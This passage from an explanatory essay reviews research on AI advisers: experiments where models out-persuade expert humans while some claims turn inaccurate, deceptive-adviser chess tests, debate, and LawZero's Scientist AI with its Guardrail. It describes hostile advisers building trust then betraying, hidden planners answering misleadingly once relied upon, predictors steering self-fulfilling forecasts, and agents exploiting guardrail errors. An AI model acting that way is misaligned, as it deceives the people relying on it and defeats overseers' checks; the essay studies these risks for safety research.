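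The models' claims were mostly accurate: 81% passed an automated check that the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one of the studies, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%.

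The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests that a model restricted to true statements would still be persuasive, though the researchers didn't test such a model.

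### Against debating champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, 6,923 participants exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and weren't told which it was. The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues, and the researchers again instructed the models to argue by giving information.

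| Human persuaders | Their experience or preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 points |
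| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours studying the AI that beat them | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After it, they used more facts, but their measured persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been chance.

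The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Much of its advantage seems to come from supplying more information than a person can type in the time available.

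In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI instructed to explain what donations achieve increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

People were bad at noticing false claims. Participants whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A manager's feeling that her adviser is honest is therefore a poor check. Knowing the subject helps somewhat, since the AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about it.

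When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also found no lasting effect on donations. This is reassuring about people's long-term political views, but less so about the manager's decision, because the manager will choose the rota soon after reading the page.

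The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and the persuaders didn't include experienced salespeople or politicians. Still, these experiments support Karnofsky's critics on the important point that a system that can only write to people can influence them more than experts can. The experiments don't show that such a system will have an incentive to do so, because the researchers told it to persuade.

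### Testing advisers at the chessboard

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to study advice from a much more capable system that might be hostile. A chess player gets an AI adviser that plays far better than she does. Its goal may be for her to win or for her to lose, and she knows only the probability of each. The adviser is likely enough to be hostile that always ignoring it is better than always obeying it. She can therefore benefit from the advice only if she can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

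If the hostile adviser kept suggesting terrible moves, she would stop listening, so it has to suggest moves that look good to her but fail several turns later. That requires understanding how people see the board. The best moves can look strange to people, so the friendly adviser may do better by suggesting a slightly weaker move that she will trust. Miller and colleagues add that a hostile adviser can copy whatever a friendly one says to prove its good faith.

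The researchers planned to train both advisers by having AI programs play one another, with another AI as the player. They would mainly measure how high the chance of a friendly adviser must be before the player starts using the advice. It would be a worse result if the player ignored an adviser with a 35% chance of being friendly than if she ignored only those below 20%. To check whether she used the advice, the researchers would have her choose a move before hearing it, then let her keep that move or switch to one the adviser suggested.

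Some situations would reveal little about her judgment. If a prize is behind one of three doors and only the adviser knows which, she should follow its advice whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of being friendly, even though she can't evaluate anything it says.

People later tried a version with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in November 2023, in which a player called Alex played against a chess program while three advisers suggested moves to him in a group chat. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex won, but afterwards he gave one of the deceivers a 70% chance of being the honest adviser.

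That deceiver had planned to give mostly good advice, build trust and betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that he ran out of time. At one point he invented a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped if it moved to a certain square, a move the honest adviser had supported. Analysis after the game showed that the worry was correct, so the deceiver had accidentally saved Alex from a serious mistake.

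The honest adviser recommended a winning pawn move near the end, but nobody trusted it. He later wondered whether he should have kept quiet about good moves that looked suspicious. So even an adviser who wants the reader to succeed can have a reason to choose what to say based on how she will react.

Alex said that judging suggestions was much easier than thinking of them, which is encouraging for people whose advisers are more capable than they are, though his own advisers weren't very far above his level. In a second game, a beginner had one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. Short of time, he followed a deceiver's advice and lost his queen, even though the honest adviser had told him the move was a horrible blunder. The organiser ran only these two games, which are far too few to show how often deception works, and no AI gave the advice in either.

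### Two advisers who argue

Miller and colleagues also suggested letting the friendly and hostile advisers argue in front of the player. This resembles debate, a safety method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In debate, two AIs defend different answers to a question and criticise each other's arguments. A judge picks the winner, and the developers reward it.

The reward still depends on what the judge believes, as it does for a chatbot trained on approval, but each adviser now has an opponent that gains by exposing what it left out. One adviser might tell the hospital manager that rota B will cut the average wait to 70 minutes. If the wait falls only because more patients give up and go home, its opponent can win by saying so. The manager doesn't have to find the missing fact herself, but she must recognise that it matters.

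The courtroom example shows why this could work. Suppose a defence lawyer can order more tests on the 60 defendants the judge is about to convict. The judge thinks each is as likely as not to be guilty, so even weak evidence of innocence would bring an acquittal. The prosecutor could respond with a test of his own. Whichever side is losing can gain from more evidence until the judge has no doubt left about any defendant. She then convicts only the 30 who are guilty.

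This argument holds only if both sides can obtain the evidence and the judge can understand it without effort. If either condition is not met, a debate may leave an omission uncorrected.

The opponent can't bring up information it doesn't have. Two copies of the same model will usually have learned from the same data, so they may have the same gaps. Both might have no information about the upcoming closure of a nearby clinic, which would make either rota a bad one.

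The opponent might also mention the fact without convincing the judge. The beginner at the chessboard heard the right warning and ignored it. The advisers could hardly discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they fell back on general principles, which the deceivers could use just as easily. A fact about rotas might also need a long explanation.

Another difficulty is that if one adviser makes 37 claims, its opponent may have room to answer only a few, and the participants in the 2026 experiments couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate. Equal word limits and a slower pace would probably help, since slowing the AI down removed its advantage over the coached debaters. But a short limit also forces each adviser to leave out more.

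Finally, neither adviser will volunteer a fact that hurts both sides. Suppose rotas A and B both depend on nurses working unpaid overtime, and a third rota, C, would avoid it. Neither adviser gains by mentioning the overtime, because that would make its own rota look worse too. They can argue honestly about A and B without mentioning C. The manager could reduce this risk by asking "Which rota should I use?" and letting one adviser argue for any rota.

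## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without feedback from its effects

In a debate, an adviser is still rewarded for persuading the manager. Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for computer science, wants to build a system that gains nothing from what the manager believes or does. Karnofsky expected a tool to have no wants because ordinary software has none. Bengio worries that today's training methods give AI systems goals that nobody chose, and he is looking for a method that doesn't.

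*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. It could help human scientists, check the actions that other AIs propose, and assist research on more capable AI. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. The 2025 paper had no equations, but in July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026). It sets out what such a system would need and argues that training would very rarely produce a dangerous one.

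*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. It proposes pursuing intelligence while limiting both goals and affordances, whereas tool mode limits only affordances.

The system's answers should approach what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior:

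P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

The posterior is the probability that a statement y is true, given some context x and a dataset D_n of n records. The prior, P_0, is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and it favours theories with short descriptions. No computer could calculate the posterior exactly for statements about the whole world, so the researchers would train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate it. They call an answer honest if it depends only on the prior, the data and the kinds of theory considered, not on the effects of giving it, so an honest answer can be wrong.

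### One question, from brochure to answer

Suppose the hospital manager asks whether rota B would shorten waits. The training text includes the sentence "Rota B shortens waits," from a brochure by an agency that sells rotas. A standard language model learns to predict that sentence, and becomes more likely to write it as more brochures repeat it.

For the Scientist AI, a program would first rewrite the sentence as "The agency claimed in its March brochure that rota B shortens waits." The rewritten sentence is true even if the brochure is wrong. The researchers call this step contextualization and the resulting record a communication act. In the training records, they use the plain factual form only for direct measurements, the output of computations and proven statements.

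The statement "Rota B shortens waits" then becomes a latent variable, something that nobody observed and the system has to infer. Whenever the system explains why somebody made a claim, it must also consider whether the claim is true. Say that B has a 30% chance of working before anyone reads the brochure. The agency would praise B 90% of the time if it worked and 80% of the time if it didn't, because it sells the rota. The brochure raises the chance to only

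(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.33

An independent auditor might also praise B, which she would do 90% of the time if it worked and 10% of the time if it didn't. Her praise alone would raise the chance that B works from 30% to 79%. Fifty websites that copied the agency's brochure would add almost nothing, because they would repeat its claims whether or not B worked. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point, arguing that if the internet were flooded with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would mainly learn about the people making them.

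Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it, and labelling statements correctly can be difficult. For example, the hospital's software might log an average wait of 70 minutes after leaving out everyone who gave up and went home. If the contextualization program recorded "patients waited 70 minutes on average" as a fact, training would reward the Predictor for repeating the software's mistake, much as the SmartVault's wrong labels rewarded the human simulator. "The software calculated 70 minutes" would be a safer record. The researchers want the program to treat most sources as communication acts, which should prevent many such errors, but doing this too often would leave the Predictor few plain facts to learn from.

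The Predictor can give the manager a probability directly, or it can use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that bear on the question. Waits fell at another hospital after it adopted B, and the Predictor's direct estimate is 60%. The Explainer proposes "The flu season ended that week." The Predictor gives this an 80% chance of being true, and puts B's chance of working at 20% if it is true and 70% if it isn't. Averaging the two gives

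0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30

In practice, the system would sample several sets of statements and average the results. A perfect Predictor would give the same probability by either route, whichever statements the Explainer chose, so the gap between 60% and 30% is an error that training should reduce. This is a useful defence against an adviser that selects convenient facts, since the selection can't change a perfect Predictor's probability. But the selection could still change the manager's impression if she read the statements and ignored the number.

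Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the component proposing explanations may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments. They rely on the Predictor, which they call the estimator, to judge those arguments neutrally. The manager could also see the proposed statements and check for herself when the flu season ended. These statements enter the calculation in a defined way, unlike a reasoning model's two pages of working.

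Before she sees any of this, the scaffold, which is the code around the Predictor, runs a check called the Guardrail. It asks the same Predictor how likely a specified harm H would be if the system released the answer, and how likely if it withheld it. The check compares the log-odds of the two probabilities:

increase = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer and p₀ the probability without it. If the chance of a death in the waiting room this month is 1.5% with the answer and 1% without it, the formula gives an increase of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would withhold the answer and show that it had made no prediction, which is more candid than a page that silently omits a trial. But the rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, and a hospital in a crisis may need one. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases require a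 separate analysis.

### What a confident answer would mean

Bengio (2025) said in a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that such a system might withhold things it knew but wouldn't lie when it was highly confident. The 2026 paper defines the failure he wants to avoid. At a tolerance of 0.1, the system fails if it gives a statement more than a 95% chance when its posterior probability is below 90%, or less than a 5% chance when its posterior probability is above 10%.

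Bengio and colleagues prove that enough training makes these failures arbitrarily rare, provided that the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask. That condition is an assumption, and the proof depends mostly on it. The result also covers only typical questions, so the Predictor could still give confident, wrong answers to a few unusual ones.

It is rarely certain whether a rota will work, so the manager might never get a confident yes or no. She could instead ask whether the posterior probability that rota B works is between 25% and 35%. The data and the prior determine the answer, although calculating it may take more computing power than anyone has.

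### Training that ignores consequences

Contextualization is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people. The second requirement, consequence-invariant training, is that training must not favour a model because of the effects its predictions would have once deployed. This applies to the loss, each update to the model and the choice between saved versions.

The newspaper broke this rule when it kept whichever of two bank forecasters had the lower loss on live events. The rule allows retraining on old records, even if earlier forecasts influenced them. It also allows asking the Predictor about consequences, such as how depositors would react to a forecast, as long as training doesn't reward it for making them react.

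In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio said that earlier researchers had assumed they needed reinforcement learning to train oracles to make good predictions. A system trained that way might lie now to get more computing power for later predictions, or to make the world simpler to predict. The counterfactual oracle avoids much of this by earning rewards only when nobody reads its answer, while the Scientist AI would earn no reward from live events.

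Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the requirement. They imagine rearranging the possible futures in any way that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If σ is such a rearrangement, training must satisfy

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

Here Q_t is the Predictor after t steps of training, and ν gives the probability of moving from one Predictor to the next. The equation means that training treats a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart identically. If training rewarded forecasts for making a share price rise, swapping rises and falls would change which Predictor training favoured, and the equation would not hold.

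### Steering an exchange rate

The researchers illustrate the symmetry with a number that moves one step up or down at a time. Suppose it is an exchange rate, measured in cents above or below its level when the Predictor went into use. Traders believe the forecasts, so the chance of a rise is whatever the Predictor announces, within limits of 25% and 75%.

Every announcement within those limits makes itself true, so accuracy can't determine which one to make. A Predictor could push the rate towards +3 cents, and keep a perfect record, by announcing a 75% chance of a rise whenever the rate was below that and a 25% chance whenever it was above it.

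In this example, swapping up with down is one of the permitted rearrangements. If the swap leaves the Predictor unchanged, then for any position z,

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

The table shows the announced chance of a rise under two ways of steering:

| Rate, in cents from the start | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards +3 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Steering towards 0 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

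Steering towards +3 breaks the rule, because an announcement of 75% at +2 requires 25% at −2, and the only permitted announcement at 0 is 50%. Steering towards 0 satisfies the rule everywhere. A Predictor with this symmetry therefore can't steer towards an off-centre target, but it could hold the rate at its starting level, which might benefit some traders.

More symmetry gives more protection. In the researchers' second example, the number moves around a circle from a random starting point. No position is special, so a Predictor with all the circle's symmetries can't steer the number towards any of them. In a real case, the strength of the protection depends on how many useful symmetries exist, and there may be few, since a bank's failure, for example, isn't a mirror image of its survival. It also depends on whether the system's language can express those symmetries. Bengio and colleagues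 don't analyse either condition.

They prove that the exact posterior has the required symmetry, but they don't expect a partly trained Predictor to have it, because its errors will be lopsided. They therefore impose the requirement on the training process. They admit that whether training met it is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour. The manager couldn't confirm it by reading any number of answers, so she would have to rely on someone who had examined how LawZero trained the system.

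### The chance of a dangerous Predictor

Training starts from random numbers and passes through many imperfect Predictors on the way to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the Guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

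Both factors are defined using bands of Predictors with roughly equal loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when their parameters are random. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous before training, and training multiplies the share by no more than 100, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. If training could multiply the share by a million, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

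The proof takes only a few lines, because a share below the limit in every band is also below it overall. It is harder to show that the two factors are small.

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms 100 healthy users. The Guardrail would have to wrongly approve about 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be

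0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

That number is tiny almost entirely because it assumes that errors are independent. The researchers offer it only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't make this assumption. Suppose that 1% of Predictors share a single fault, such as treating flattery as harmless, that causes all 10,000 errors. The dangerous share is then 1%. Shared faults are a serious possibility because a neural network uses the same internal numbers to answer many similar questions. In an appendix, the researchers acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

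Bengio's talk used the game of Go to explain the rarity. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, a random player finds a winning sequence with probability 10^−200. Yet AlphaGo won because its developers trained it to win. When training searches for a rare system, its rarity among random systems is no protection, and C_bad would be enormous.

Consequence-invariant training removes the direct reward for dangerous behaviour, which is a good reason to expect C_bad to be much smaller. But training could still favour dangerous behaviour indirectly, if something that helps a Predictor fit the data also happens to make it dangerous.

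Nobody can calculate either factor in practice. The researchers suggest training many Predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R_shell is small if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim.

The mathematics is easier to judge once the proofs are separated from their assumptions:

| Statement | Status |
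|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the researchers' model |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad really limits the effect of training in every band |
| Confident errors become rare with more training | Proved, if the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask |
| The Predictor does approach the posterior on them | Assumed |
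| Questions in the factual form keep their ordinary meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued informally, with no specific case established |
| The exact posterior is safe behind the Guardrail | Assumed, and needs checking for each use |

A reader who doubts that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result. If the Predictor eventually matches the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the Guardrail, then the finished system is safe. This result does not cover earlier versions of the system.

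The bound helps the manager only a little, because it covers harms that require many coordinated errors. If the Predictor inflated one probability for rota B, perhaps because she likes B, that wouldn't make it dangerous in this sense. Her protection against that error comes from the argument about accuracy and the absence of any reward for pleasing her.

LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This fairly describes the training goal, since large, coordinated lies would also be large errors. But it is too strong for the whole system, because the Guardrail improves safety by withholding answers, including some that would be accurate and useful. The release does state that its case rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

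### When the answer changes the outcome

For a question such as whether a bank will suffer a run, the Predictor estimates the outcome separately for each possible announcement. The scaffold then looks for an announcement q that remains correct after publication:

q = Q(run | the newspaper announces q)

With the first bank formula, only 50% passes. Neither the Predictor nor the scaffold gains from making the outcome more predictable.

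Oesterheld and colleagues' curve had three honest forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the system needs a way to choose among them. In an example Bengio gave 80,000 Hours, people vote for whichever candidate the AI predicts will win, so either prediction would be correct. The 2026 paper assigns this choice to the scaffold, under written criteria that people can audit, which may include preferring the answer with less predicted harm. That criterion would select the 10% forecast for the bank, which would probably survive as a result.

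Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the answer that commits least about the future. For the bank, this might mean 60%, the forecast closest to even odds. The system still has influence under either rule. In the election, the first rule gives power to whoever defines harm, and a forecast chosen by the second could still decide the winner. Voters wouldn't be misled about the forecast's accuracy, and outsiders could at least inspect the rule. The 2025 paper suggested withholding answers that would influence elections, which seems wiser in this case.

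The 2025 paper also proposed making predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. Like a counterfactual oracle's forecasts, these predictions may stop being correct once people read them. The newer approach avoids this drawback if the Predictor can accurately estimate the effects of announcements that nobody has made, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest also training the Predictor on artificial cases in which forecasts change what happens, but learning from small examples may not be enough to predict how millions of depositors will behave.

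### Goals that nobody rewarded

A network might develop a goal of its own even if training never rewards one. Part of it could learn to plan, predicting well throughout training and then giving misleading answers once people rely on it. Its answers on old records might look the same as an honest Predictor's.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound applies whether a hidden planner or an ordinary error causes the harm, because either would have to produce a coordinated pattern of mistakes on the Guardrail's questions. They also require training to give substantial weight to those questions, including what would happen if the system released a particular answer. This weakens the objection, but the reply still depends on the claims that such patterns are rare and that training won't accidentally favour them.

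The reply also depends on how training begins. A network with random weights can't pursue a complicated plan, but an existing language model has already learned to imitate people who can. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his mathematical guarantees require training from scratch. He thinks retraining an existing model on contextualized data would be much cheaper and could still make it more honest, but LawZero would have to demonstrate the improvement in honesty by experiment.

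An audience member at Bengio's talk asked whether a system that can predict agents must be able to act as one. Bengio's answer depends on the two forms of statement. If the manager asks what the agency would say about rota B, the Predictor should forecast a sales pitch. If she asks whether B shortens waits, it should give its own estimate. The Predictor can still produce a sales pitch, so operators would have to control who can ask for one. Fornasiere and colleagues propose letting the public ask only factual questions, and none about how agents would behave.

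### What the system can't put into words

The distinction between a claim and a fact also addresses part of the latent-knowledge problem. In the SmartVault, the guard could ask the Predictor "Is the diamond in the room?" or "Would a person watching the video say that it is?" The hope is that the Predictor will learn to answer these differently, even though nobody labelled any case where a flawless recording hid a theft.

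Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, a missing diamond could explain many different records, such as a weight reading, an insurance claim and a thief's later confession, while an account based only on what people would say has to explain each one separately. Second, the system uses the same ordinary language for what it observes and what it infers, so what it learns about the word "diamond" in one context should carry over to others.

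These reasons are plausible, but they don't guarantee that "the diamond is in the room" will keep its ordinary meaning. It might come to mean "every test known to people would indicate that the diamond is in the room". The two meanings would agree in almost every record and differ only when a theft was beyond human detection. When someone at the talk asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out.

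The researchers propose to test for drift with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. These tests would probably catch many failures, but they would be least informative about the SmartVault's worst case, because people can't grade the answers without knowing roughly what they should be.

Some internal knowledge may never correspond to a sentence. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the latent-knowledge problem is only partly solved and that a hidden planner could use information that never appears in the Explainer's statements. It argues that its safety bound doesn't require a full solution, since the planner would still have to cause the coordinated errors that the bound covers. This may protect the public from a large hidden plot, but it doesn't give the guard a way to find out that one diamond was stolen.

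### Competition from agents

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticises the 2025 proposal on different grounds. It argues that the best way to do science is to seek out information, so a system that can't do this will always be behind agents that can. It adds that working out causes from observed correlations requires either acting or making assumptions about causality.

A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The author answered that this would give an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. The author underestimates what records can contain. A randomised medical trial is evidence about the effects of an action, and the Predictor can learn from it without running the trial. But if existing trials don't settle a new question, somebody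 has to run another one.

Bengio proposes that other parts of the system, or people, do the acting. The Predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reveal and how likely it is to cause harm. Code around the Predictor can then recommend an experiment, whose results can become data for a later training run. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that the training could reuse the neural networks, computing methods and most of the text that companies already use, so he doesn't expect it to cost much more than their current training. Using a Scientist AI to monitor an existing agent of the same size would roughly double the computing needed, because both would have to be trained.

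The forum post's other objection is that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building a dangerous agent. The Guardrail could withhold that answer if the Predictor recognised the danger. A program could create an agent more directly by repeatedly asking an oracle what to do and then doing it, as Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. Bengio now intends to build a similar agent, which would ask the Predictor which action is likely to achieve the user's goal without causing harm.

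An agent that searches through enough actions may find one whose danger the Guardrail underestimates, just as the SmartVault's search could find a way past a probe. Bengio concedes that defending an imperfect Guardrail against a fully adversarial agent is "hopeless". He proposes training the agent and the Guardrail as parts of one network, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the Guardrail's errors. He also proposes rejecting actions when the Guardrail's estimate is uncertain. The 2026 guarantee doesn't cover agents built this way, and LawZero is still researching them.

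Bengio told 80,000 Hours, before the 2026 paper came out, that the main experiments were still plans. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, and he expected talks with governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. He thought the larger sum would be enough for a proof of concept, though still tiny compared with what the leading companies have. He wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, and to retrain more capable existing ones, to see whether this makes them more honest without making them less capable.
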